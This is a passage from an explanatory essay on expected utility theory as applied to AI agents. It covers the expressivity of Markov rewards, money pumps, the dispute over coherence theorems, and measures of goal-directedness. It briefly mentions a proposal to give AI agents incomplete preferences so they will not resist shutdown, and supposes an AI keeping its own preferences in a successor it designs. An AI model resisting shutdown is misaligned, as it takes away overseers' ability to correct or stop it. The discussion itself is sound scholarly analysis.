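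Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checking by computer whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

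Another of their examples cannot be represented by a utility function over histories either. Suppose the only acceptable policy is one that would press button 1 in a room the agent never enters. An otherwise identical policy that would press button 2 there leads to the same histories, so no function of histories can rank it lower. This matters little for describing behaviour, because the two policies never behave differently.

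Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what a Markov reward requires. If preferences over histories satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, we can always define a reward for each step as the utility of the history after the step minus its utility before. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them may require a complete memory of the past. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom. Adding a step t to the start of a history h must then change its utility in a simple way:

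u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse their ranking. The agent with two rooms breaks this axiom, because button 2 is the better choice in the second room if the agent pressed button 1 in the first, and the worse choice if it pressed button 2 there.

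A standard example of expected utility maximisation is a risk-averse agent whose utility is the square root of its total winnings. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't express this kind of risk aversion. Each further pound is worth less the more the agent has already won, and the current state may not include its past winnings.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that using several rewards at once can pick out every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. But Bowling and colleagues point out that this gain comes from giving up at least one of the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related point about single rewards, arguing that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has already excluded goals that involve options the agent can't compare or values it can't trade off.

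### Ranking every policy

Representing a whole ranking of policies is harder than representing the single policy an agent follows. Skalse and Abate think the ranking is what matters in training, because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also distinguish better suboptimal policies from worse ones.

Suppose a designer wants a delivery robot to make as many deliveries as possible, provided that the chance of an accident is at most 1%. A fast policy makes ten deliveries with a 2% chance of an accident, and a slow policy makes one delivery with no risk of an accident. The designer prefers the slow policy because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether the robot goes out. The fast policy then makes five deliveries on average with a 1% chance of an accident, which is within the limit, and the slow policy makes half a delivery on average.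 The designer now prefers the fast policy.

This reversal violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example. Defining utility over histories doesn't remove the violation, because the limit applies to the chance of an accident, which is a property of the lottery and not of any one history. Shah's recipe can represent whichever policy the robot follows, but it can't represent the designer's ranking of all policies.

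Some goals also depend on what an agent could have done. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction that it should always be *able* to return to its starting point. Two robots can have identical histories of observations and actions even if a door has locked unnoticed behind one of them, but only the other has followed the instruction. If we know how the environment works, we can write a reward that penalises going through such doors. Skalse and Abate prove that, trivial cases aside, no single reward represents a goal of this kind correctly in every environment.

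We can fix many of the failures of Markov rewards by including more in the state. If the state on the grid also records the direction of the agent's first move, a reward of 1 for each later move in that direction is enough to make the agent keep going that way. Including the whole history gives us Shah's recipe again, which fits every deterministic policy. The model is this general because we can choose what counts as part of an outcome. For example, we can describe the twitching robot as a maximiser by including its movements in the outcome, but if we leave them out, it has no reason to twitch.

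## Must a capable agent satisfy the axioms?

When outcomes are ordinary things such as fruit or sums of money, the expected utility model excludes a lot of behaviour. According to an influential argument, capable agents will avoid this behaviour because it is wasteful. The argument has two premises:

1. If an agent violates any of the four axioms, someone could offer it a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it worse off for certain.
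2. A sufficiently capable agent would not accept such a series of trades.

Philosophers call a series of trades that leaves an agent with a sure loss a money pump, and they call an agent exploitable if it would accept one. Omohundro and Yudkowsky both made versions of an argument with two premises, that an agent that violates any of the four axioms is exploitable and that a sufficiently capable agent is not. If both premises are true, a sufficiently capable agent satisfies all four axioms and acts as if it maximised expected utility. The philosopher Adam Bales rejected both premises in 2023.

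### Paying to go round in a circle

The best-known money pump exploits circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and its tastes don't change over time. It starts with an apple and pays a trader a penny for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps, it has the apple back and three pence less. If it likes money, it is worse off by its own standards, and the trader can repeat the process.

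This pump fails if the agent knows that exactly three offers are coming. It can work out that if it holds the carrot, it will pay to swap it for the apple. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave it holding the apple and three pence poorer, so it declines and keeps the banana. It has paid a penny for something it prefers to the apple, which is no loss.

Even an agent that looks ahead can lose money on a different set of offers. The agent can buy a carrot for a penny now, or wait. If it waits, it can take a free banana, or wait again. If it waits twice, it can have either a free apple or a free carrot. At the last stage it would take the apple, so at the second it would take the banana, and at the first it pays a penny for the carrot. But it could have had the carrot for free by waiting twice and choosing it over the apple. It could avoid the loss only by sticking to that plan, even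 though it would prefer the apple at the last stage.

Money pumps assume that the same outcome can occur more than once. Ngo questions this assumption in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), where a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single time, so to apply them to this journey we must decide what counts as the same outcome. Even if an outcome is the state of the world at a single time rather than a whole journey, the traveller never returns to the same one, because they are older when they get back.

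We could ignore such details and count only the city, but a coarse description can leave out what an agent cares about. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in the last year may not show whether anyone read it in earlier years.

Schwarz suggests a way round this problem in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* We can imagine someone who cares only about money, so that the same outcome can easily occur at several points. A decision rule that makes this person lose money for certain is a bad rule for them. If the same rule connects beliefs and desires to choices for everyone, it is a bad rule for people with other desires too. Schwarz thinks expected utility maximisation is plausibly the simplest rule that passes this test. His suggestion may help justify the model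 as a standard of rationality, but real agents need not all follow the same rule.

### Continuity has no money pump

Bales's main objection to the first premise is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The walker who refused to take any risk of stealing an umbrella illustrates the closest thing to such a pump.

Suppose an agent who wants to avoid stealing is about to take an umbrella that is probably hers, and for a penny she can swap it for one that is certainly hers. She pays whether the chance of a mistake is 10% or one in a billion. This may seem excessive, but she doesn't take a sure loss, because each time she gets something she wants, a lower risk of stealing.

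Bales doubts that capable agents would avoid behaviour like this. An AI system designed to promote wellbeing might consider infinite suffering infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed price to remove any chance of it. It also isn't clear that anyone could exploit such a system. If a stranger offered to prevent infinite suffering in return for £100, the system would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere.

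One could drop continuity from the argument and conclude only that capable agents satisfy the other three axioms. Such agents might rank several utility functions by priority, as in Hausner's theory. Bales also suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption. That is reasonable in a model, but the argument then no longer shows that capable agents must satisfy continuity.

### Losing out through missing preferences

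An agent that violates completeness can also lose out. Suppose the person who couldn't compare teaching with carpentry, even when teaching paid an extra £100 a year, is offered the better-paid teaching job. They swap that offer for the carpentry job, since they don't prefer either, and then swap the carpentry job for the teaching job without the extra £100. They end up with £100 a year less than if they had kept the first offer.

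But their preferences only allowed these swaps and didn't require them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proposed training AI agents to have missing preferences so that they won't resist shutdown, points out that an agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, someone who gave up the better-paid teaching job would keep the carpentry job.

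Thornley also shows that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which trades are coming, reasons backwards from the last one, and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent looks ahead, so it turns down an option X only if at least one later option is no worse than X. The policy then rules out the later options that are worse than X. No remaining option can be worse than a ruled-out one, because by transitivity it would also be worse than X.

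### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI often refer to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse for it than another available strategy. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none proves this. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey concern which preferences can be represented this way, not whether other preferences lead to losses.

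Other results do concern losses, but their scope is narrower. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and also 60% confident that it won't might pay 60p for each of two tickets, one paying £1 if it rains and the other £1 if it doesn't. They pay £1.20 and get back £1 whether or not it rains. This is an argument for having beliefs that obey the laws of probability, but it doesn't limit what the person prefers.

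The complete class theorem comes closer to what these writers need. It shows that a policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities exactly when no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. For example, suppose a leaky umbrella is worth 5 to a walker in the rain and 7 otherwise, while a sound one is worth 8 in both cases. The sound umbrella then has the higher expected utility whatever the chance of rain. However, the theorem takes the numbers 5, 7 and 8 as given, and someone who can't compare getting wet with carrying an umbrella has no such numbers. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

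Yudkowsky replied that money pumps could fill this gap. A trader can charge pennies to an agent with circular preferences, and if the agent has no preference between two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle. He argued that this, together with the complete class theorem, gives at least one coherence theorem.

Thornley answered that an agent following his policy would refuse the harmful swaps. He also argued that the penny argument rules out only cyclic preferences, whereas transitivity rules out some non-cyclic ones too. For example, an agent might prefer a carrot to a banana and a banana to an apple, but have no preference between the carrot and the apple. Its preferences aren't transitive, but they don't form a cycle.

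Yudkowsky objected that a rock would serve just as well as a counterexample, since the theorem doesn't apply to something without preferences. He asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future, avoids such losses and can't be viewed as an expected utility maximiser. Thornley replied that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all options, so its preferences can be complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version of A, but has no preference between B and either version of A.

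This answers the logical point, but doesn't show that such an agent is likely to exist. Thornley accepted that anyone who tried to build the most powerful agent possible, without understanding it precisely, could well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. He mainly objected to the claim that a powerful agent that lacks some preferences at first would probably acquire them later. He also came to doubt the assumption that an AI system knows in advance what trades it will face. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works when the aim is to model behaviour.

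### A committee that must agree

An agent can also lose by passing up improvements. Wentworth once argued that a committee of utility maximisers that acts only when all its members agree cannot be exploited, even though no single utility function represents its preferences. He was thinking of financial markets, which are hard to exploit but may not act like a single maximiser. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that this was wrong, because the members could do better by signing a contract that completes the committee's preferences.

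They imagine that they are sharing a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Some of their utilities are as follows.

| | David Lorell | John Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose that on half of all evenings they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. Each person's first choice is worth 3 to him, his second 2 and his third 1. If they veto every swap, David averages 2 and John 1.5. If they agree in advance to accept every swap, David averages 2.5 and John 2.

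The contract needs adjusting if one offer is more common than the other. Suppose they have mushroom on a quarter of evenings and anchovy on the rest. Accepting every swap would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. But if he always accepts anchovy in place of mushroom, and accepts pepperoni in place of anchovy only a third of the time, at random, they have anchovy as often as before and pepperoni as often as they used to have mushroom. David's average rises to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

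Wentworth and Lorell conclude that groups of this kind have an incentive to turn themselves into a single utility maximiser. They acknowledge several weaknesses in the argument. The members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. They might also disagree about how often each offer will come, although they could then bet against each other or buy insurance. The argument also doesn't show that the group would maximise expected utility, because the utility function only has to rank the pizzas. A committee with a complete ranking could still violate independence when choosing between lotteries.

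Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that agents can avoid these losses without completing their preferences. He replied to Wentworth and Lorell that they implicitly assume an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. If the committee knows it will be offered anchovy for its mushroom pizza and then pepperoni for the anchovy, it can compare whole plans. Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee can plan to accept both swaps without ranking anchovy against either topping.

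Petersen's rule draws on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, in which Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, only that preferences avoid cycles containing a strict preference. Petersen's agent considers the plans it finds acceptable at each point and picks any that was not previously worse than another. He proves that an agent that does this and reasons backwards from the end never accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

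One commenter objected that this rule might just complete the preferences at the start instead of gradually. In the pizza example, the committee would plan to accept every swap and would then behave as if it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Petersen replies that acting on a plan is different from having preferred it. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay when it set off.

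The reply is less convincing when the agent doesn't know what options it will face, because choosing one option can then limit later choices. Petersen proves that when such agents face a series of choices without chance events, the number of options they can't compare with each other limits how much more complete their preferences can become. If no new options appear, their preferences don't become any more complete.

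So avoiding losses doesn't require complete preferences. Complete preferences are arguably still simpler, since an agent that has them needs no special rule for remembering what it turned down. This may make them more likely in practice, but that claim is weaker than the first premise.

### Plans that change halfway

People with the Allais pattern violate the independence axiom. A two-stage version of the urn problem, with its 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue, shows how this could lead to a loss. Someone draws a ball and says whether it is red. If it is red, the player gets nothing. If not, she can take £1,000 or bet on green, winning £1,200 if the ball is green and nothing if it is blue.

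Suppose a ball is drawn, and a player who learns that it isn't red can either take £1,000 or bet on green, which gives her a 95% chance of £1,200. Before the draw, a player with the Allais pattern plans to bet on green if a red ball pays nothing, but to take the £1,000 if a red ball also pays £1,000. Once she knows that the ball isn't red, she faces the same choice in both games. If she considers only what can still happen, she must choose the same option in both, so she abandons her plan in one of them.

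Suppose she now prefers the certain £1,000. In the game where red pays nothing, she starts with a ticket that pays £1,000 if the ball isn't red. A trader charges her £1 to swap it for the bet on green. If the ball isn't red, the trader then charges another £1 to swap back, leaving her £2 worse off than if she had never traded. If the ball is red, she loses £1.

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and its choices depend only on what is still possible. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay by Ihor, emphasises that carrying out its plans is enough for an agent to escape the pump. The player could pay £1 for the bet on green and then refuse to swap back, which would leave her with the gamble she wanted and no guaranteed loss. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

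She could instead predict that she would swap back, and so refuse the first swap. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. Ihor first presented it as another safe option, but later accepted Thornley's objection that it can still lead to a loss. Suppose the first swap is free, and the player can pay £1 in advance to have the trader withdraw the second offer. She pays, because she wants the bet on green and expects that she would otherwise swap it back. But she could have had the same bet for free by refusing the second swap.

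Resolute choice has its own critics. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences when it carries out the plan or change those preferences, which doesn't defend the original ones. Ihor replies that the agent's preferences were about the whole course of events all along, so they never change. A real agent also has no obvious starting point at which to settle its plan. Gustafsson's argument matters for what is rational, but someone could still build a program that fixes a policy at the start and carries it out, which is enough if we want to know what capable agents could be like.

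### Choosing a whole policy in advance

Some researchers have proposed agents of roughly this kind for other reasons. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy in advance and keeps to it, whatever it observes later. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant argues that the usual arguments for expected utility assume that an agent stops caring about possibilities once it learns they didn't happen. An updateless agent still cares about them, so he concludes that the concept of expected utility maximisation is a mistake.

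Suppose a mother has one treat and would rather toss a coin between her children, Abbie and Ben, than choose one herself. She tosses the coin and Abbie wins. If the mother considers only what is still possible, she again has to choose between giving Abbie the treat and tossing a coin, so she wants to toss again. If each toss cost a penny, she would keep paying and never hand over the treat. An updateless mother tosses once and gives the treat to Abbie, because her policy would have given it to Ben if he had won. She still violates independence if the only outcomes are which child gets the treat, but she doesn't keep paying for more tosses.

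But an updateless agent doesn't have to violate independence. A commenter on Ihor's essay pointed out that such an agent can use a numerical utility function to choose between policies. For example, the walker who planned her umbrella use for a whole week could choose the policy with the highest expected utility. Updateless choice therefore lets an agent violate independence safely, but we need a further reason to expect that capable agents will do so.

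### Maximising long-run growth

Ihor also argues, drawing on a research programme called ergodicity economics, that an agent can violate independence by maximising the long-run growth of its wealth. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a stake grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%. A £100 stake is worth £105 on average after one toss. But if someone stakes all their money each time, one win and one loss turn £100 into £90, so in the long run they almost certainly lose nearly everything. Staking a quarter of their wealth each time gives the fastest long-run growth, about 0.6% per toss.

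A commenter replied that this is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of final wealth, which satisfies independence. The agent's utility function stays the same even though its bets depend on the situation. The reply is correct for the coin game because the logarithm turns repeated multiplication into addition.

Ihor answered that the two rules differ when gains and losses are fixed sums. An agent following the growth rule then values every pound equally, while one with logarithmic utility remains cautious. For example, suppose each has £100 and is offered an even chance of winning £60 or losing £50. The agent following the growth rule accepts because the bet gains £5 on average, but the one with logarithmic utility refuses. If each had £10,000, both would accept.

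The commenter argued that the growth rule gives poor advice when the two disagree, since treating large bets this way risks ruin. That seems right if the agent wants its wealth to keep growing. Ihor makes the stronger claim that a component shared by two gambles can change whether the growth rule uses pounds or their logarithm, and so reverse the agent's preference between the gambles, which would violate independence. But another commenter noted that Ihor doesn't give a case in which the growth maximiser sticks to a plan that it would abandon if it considered only what was still possible. Without such a case, it is hard to see how long-run growth supports resolute choice.

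### Do capable agents avoid exploitation?

The second premise is that capable agents are not exploitable. Bales doubts this partly because some successful institutions appear exploitable. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member's own preferences are transitive.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
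|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the board voted on one pair at a time, it could switch from Z to Y, from Y to X, and then back to Z. Elections can have a similar effect on a country if one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and the one after that prefers Z to X. Bales infers that being exploitable in this way does these institutions little harm, or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

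These examples show that an organisation can succeed without satisfying the axioms. They are weaker evidence about an AI system that faces different competitors. Companies mostly compete with other companies that have boards, so a weakness they all share may not put any of them at a disadvantage.

Bales also argues that agents gain less from satisfying the axioms than one might think. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods. A person trying to cheat an AI system could also lie to it, threaten it or use better knowledge of the stock market, and satisfying the axioms would not protect it against any of these.

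Removing every possible money pump also takes effort that developers could use to make the system better at finance. And if an agent has to consider very detailed possibilities, no practical method of calculation will always find the act with the highest expected utility. An agent that merely acts *as if* it had done the calculation faces the same difficulty, because it must still somehow arrive at the right answer. It could, however, use a coarser description of the world or settle for an approximation.

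An AI system with circular preferences has a reason to preserve them in a successor it designs. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to change at least one of these, perhaps by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, which the original system considers a change for the worse.

Bales concludes that capable agents will probably not satisfy the axioms in every situation. He thinks the risk of exploitation may still push them closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations that they encounter often or in which somebody is likely to exploit them. Humans could not exploit a money pump too complicated for them to find, so an AI system that dealt mostly with humans would have little reason to protect itself against one.

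### Pressure towards consistency

Shah argued that we can't infer goals from expected utility maximisation, because even a twitching robot can be represented as a maximiser. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that the arguments for consistency can show that some behaviour is more likely without ruling anything out. An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and change them, its makers may prefer a more consistent design, or it may lose resources to more consistent competitors.

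In her view, this pressure depends on what is going on inside the agent. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 version that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could invent a utility function that makes these choices optimal. But if the program actually wants to save its user money and is weighing its preferences inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

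Grace also describes two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. We expect the arguing couple to settle their dispute eventually and drive off. Agents with conflicting preferences may likewise change in ways their present behaviour doesn't reveal.

Grace expects the changes to be small. If an agent sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue balls and sometimes wants fifteen, it will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve. It is unlikely to come to value one exact sequence of trades. A fixed rate also wastes less effort, so Grace thinks that greater consistency usually makes an agent pursue its goals more effectively. She acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made humans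 consistent.

Shah largely agreed with this once they had clarified what they meant. If an agent already cares about fairly simple things, he thinks pressure towards consistency could make it pursue them more systematically. He had been objecting to an earlier step, the inference that an agent cares about something because it is intelligent. His example was an expert system, a program that answers questions in a specialised field. It might become extremely capable and still not be accurately described as caring about anything.

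Ngo goes further in his reply, doubting that we know what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility "on the inside". Grace distinguishes an agent's preferences from its behaviour, but when she tries to say what counts as a preference, she relies on whether it tends to produce certain behaviour. Ngo compares utility to health points in a computer game. A character dies when its points run out, and one could prove theorems about why more points are better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but this doesn't mean they contain a quantity of health points.

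Another commenter answered that a good system of health points would be very useful to doctors deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought it would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and tissues. His comparison seems fair. Utilities can help us predict what an agent will choose even if we learn little from them about how it works. But Grace's argument depends on conflicts inside the agent, so we would need a way to identify those conflicts.

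Agents may also respond to the pressure without becoming expected utility maximisers. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that keeps losing money to one pump might adopt a simple fix for that pump, which would leave it with less reason to revise the rest of its preferences. Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down could be such a fix.

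## How can one test whether the model fits?

Because of Shah's recipe, no record of what an agent did can refute the bare claim that it maximises expected utility. We can test the claim only if we limit the outcomes the agent may care about, or the utility functions it may have, before we look at its behaviour. We call the expected utility model with such a limit a restricted model.

### Limits on outcomes and utilities

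The simplest limit is a list of outcomes fixed in advance. Suppose a walker's only outcomes are carrying the umbrella, staying dry without it and getting wet, and we record whether she takes it at each of ten rain forecasts. Her choices could form any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. As the chance of rain rises, an expected utility maximiser switches at most once between leaving the umbrella and taking it, which allows only 20 patterns. If we also assume that she would rather be dry than wet, she can switch only from leaving it to taking it, and 11 patterns remain. A walker who tossed a coin at every forecast would pass this test about 1% of the time. But an agent can also fail because the list leaves out something it cares about, as Sen's polite guest does if the outcomes are only slices of cake.

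A looser limit lets utility depend on anything about the state of the world except the agent's own actions. The twitching robot then does not count as a maximiser. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that any measure of how far a system pursues goals needs some limit of this kind, because otherwise every policy maximises a utility function tailored to it. But leaving out actions also excludes the trading program with a rule against illegal trades, even though it is reasonable to call that program a maximiser.

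Another approach is to allow any utility function but prefer simple ones. We can also estimate the utilities from some of the agent's choices and use them to predict the rest. Shah's recipe fails that test because it can't predict new choices.

New choices test the model best when they differ in kind from the old ones. Suppose a walker takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, so we again give carrying it a utility of 8. The rule "takes it when the forecast is above 20%" predicts her choices at other forecasts equally well. Now suppose that on a day with no rain forecast she has to cross a park where the sprinklers have a 30% chance of soaking her. The utilities predict she will take the umbrella, but the rule predicts she won't.

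### Passing by luck

Even a restricted model can pass a test too easily. Suppose we offer an agent every pair from a set of n options once and check whether its choices contain a cycle. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and two possible choices for each, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns of choices.

If a pattern has no cycle, one option must win all its comparisons. Otherwise we could keep moving from each option to one that beat it until we returned to an earlier one, completing a cycle. The same argument applies to the remaining options, so one of them must beat all the rest, and so on. Every pattern without a cycle is therefore a ranking, and n options have n! = n × (n − 1) × ... × 1 rankings.

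| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns without a cycle | Chance that random choices pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed an index that accounts for how easy a test is to pass. It is the share of agents that pass minus the share of possible behaviour that would pass. If 90% of people avoid cycles with three options, the index is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. If only 60% avoid them with six options, it is 0.60 − 0.022, or about 0.58, so the model scores higher despite the lower pass rate. The unrestricted model scores 0 because every agent and every possible pattern of behaviour passes.

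One slip that creates a cycle gets the same score on the index as complete disorder. Someone who has a firm ranking of six options but picks the wrong one in 5% of pairwise choices will get all fifteen choices right only 46% of the time. They will pass about 60% of the time, because some slips only swap neighbours in the ranking and create no cycle. A less strict test counts how many choices would have to change to remove every cycle.

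Doing better than random choice is also weak evidence for the model. If the six options are sums from £1 to £6, nearly everyone will pass and the index will be close to 0.98, but any theory on which people like money predicts the same result. A test without lotteries can show only that an agent ranks its options. The Allais problem, which uses lotteries, does test independence, but two of the four possible pairs of answers fit expected utility theory, so someone who answers at random passes half the time.

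### Comparing descriptions by length

A more general way to penalise an overly flexible model is to count how much one has to write down to use it. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose we know the forecasts for 1,000 walks and want to record whether the walker took her umbrella each time. Listing the choices directly takes 1,000 bits.

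We could instead write down a utility function, a model of the world (how the forecast relates to getting wet), instructions for calculating expected utility, and a list of the walks on which she departed from the model. Four bits can specify one of sixteen values for carrying the umbrella. If she departed from the model on 30 walks, identifying them takes about 200 bits. That leaves almost 800 bits for the world model and the instructions before this description becomes as long as the original list. If she departed from it on 400 walks, the exceptions alone would take about 976 bits, and the model would be useless.

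But the rule "takes it above 20%" is even shorter, because it needs the same exceptions but no expected utility calculation. A utility function saves space only if the same few numbers explain many kinds of choice, such as what she does about sprinklers as well as rain.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, uses this idea to propose that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an expected utility maximiser. The twitching robot could be predicted by a program that models the whole world and picks the action that maximises a utility function rewarding whatever the twitches cause. But that program would be longer than one that prints "twitch" over and over, and would predict the robot no better. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes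 it by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the record of behaviour grows.

The post also suggests a test that depends on the observer: whether treating the system as a maximiser is the best way for *you* to predict it. Shah objected that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to the shortest-program version, which doesn't depend on what the observer knows. However, no general method can find the shortest program, so in practice researchers have to compare particular families of descriptions.

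### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two such families. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can explain a system either by its physical workings or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the target" are about equally short. A neural network that plays the board game Go is a clearer case, because a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

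Orseau and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle could move up, down, left or right. They define an agent as something that wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it, with some unknown rate of error. A device responds only to its last move and to whatever is in front of it. They calculated the probability of the triangle's movements under each family, averaging over all the agents or all the devices. We can convert these probabilities into lengths, because a sequence with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to record. For example, a sequence with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits.

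| Movement | Bits, as a device | Bits, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Heading for one balloon, then changing to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon is still classified as an agent's behaviour, because few devices would get there at all. The 44 bits for the change of balloon come from a version of the agent that can switch goals. If the agent has to keep one goal throughout, its description takes 133 bits, and the behaviour is classified as a device's instead. The classification can therefore depend on what the modeller allows an agent to do.

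If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 99.9% for the direct trip to the magenta balloon and 8% for the random movement. With four directions, a plain list of moves takes 2 bits a step, so 100 random steps take 200 bits. The agent and device descriptions of the random movement are both longer than this list, so neither is useful, and the 92% probability of a device means only that the device description is the shorter of the two.

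The method also depends on the four goals that Orseau and colleagues supplied. It classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but none of the four goals involved walls. The method also gives agents an accurate map of the grid without counting the bits for a world model, which a full count would include. And if a device can be any program, it could consist of a goal and a planning procedure, so a device description would never need to be much longer than an agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting a program's running time as well as its length, which would weaken this equivalence.

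### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimises some utility function than by guessing at random. They don't ask whether the system is an agent.

In their example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Let the utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. They compare the real mouse with a model mouse that takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β is a measure of how reliably the model optimises, from 0 for random movement up to infinity for perfect choice. The best prediction comes from the β at which the model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. On average, the logarithm of the probability that it assigns to the real mouse's moves is

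0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. As in Selten's index, the subtraction removes the success due to chance.

If we don't know an agent's utility function, we can choose which variables it may depend on, then search for the function that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a 4-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. They calculated the best policy for goals covering different numbers of squares along each of two edges, then scored each policy twice.

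| Length of the goal region | Score with the true utility function | Average score with the best one found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An agent can reach a large goal in many ways, so reaching one is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. But the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true utility function did. The utility function that best predicts an agent may therefore differ from the one its designer had in mind. The search for the best function can also miss it, which probably explains why the function it found scored below the true one for the smallest goal.

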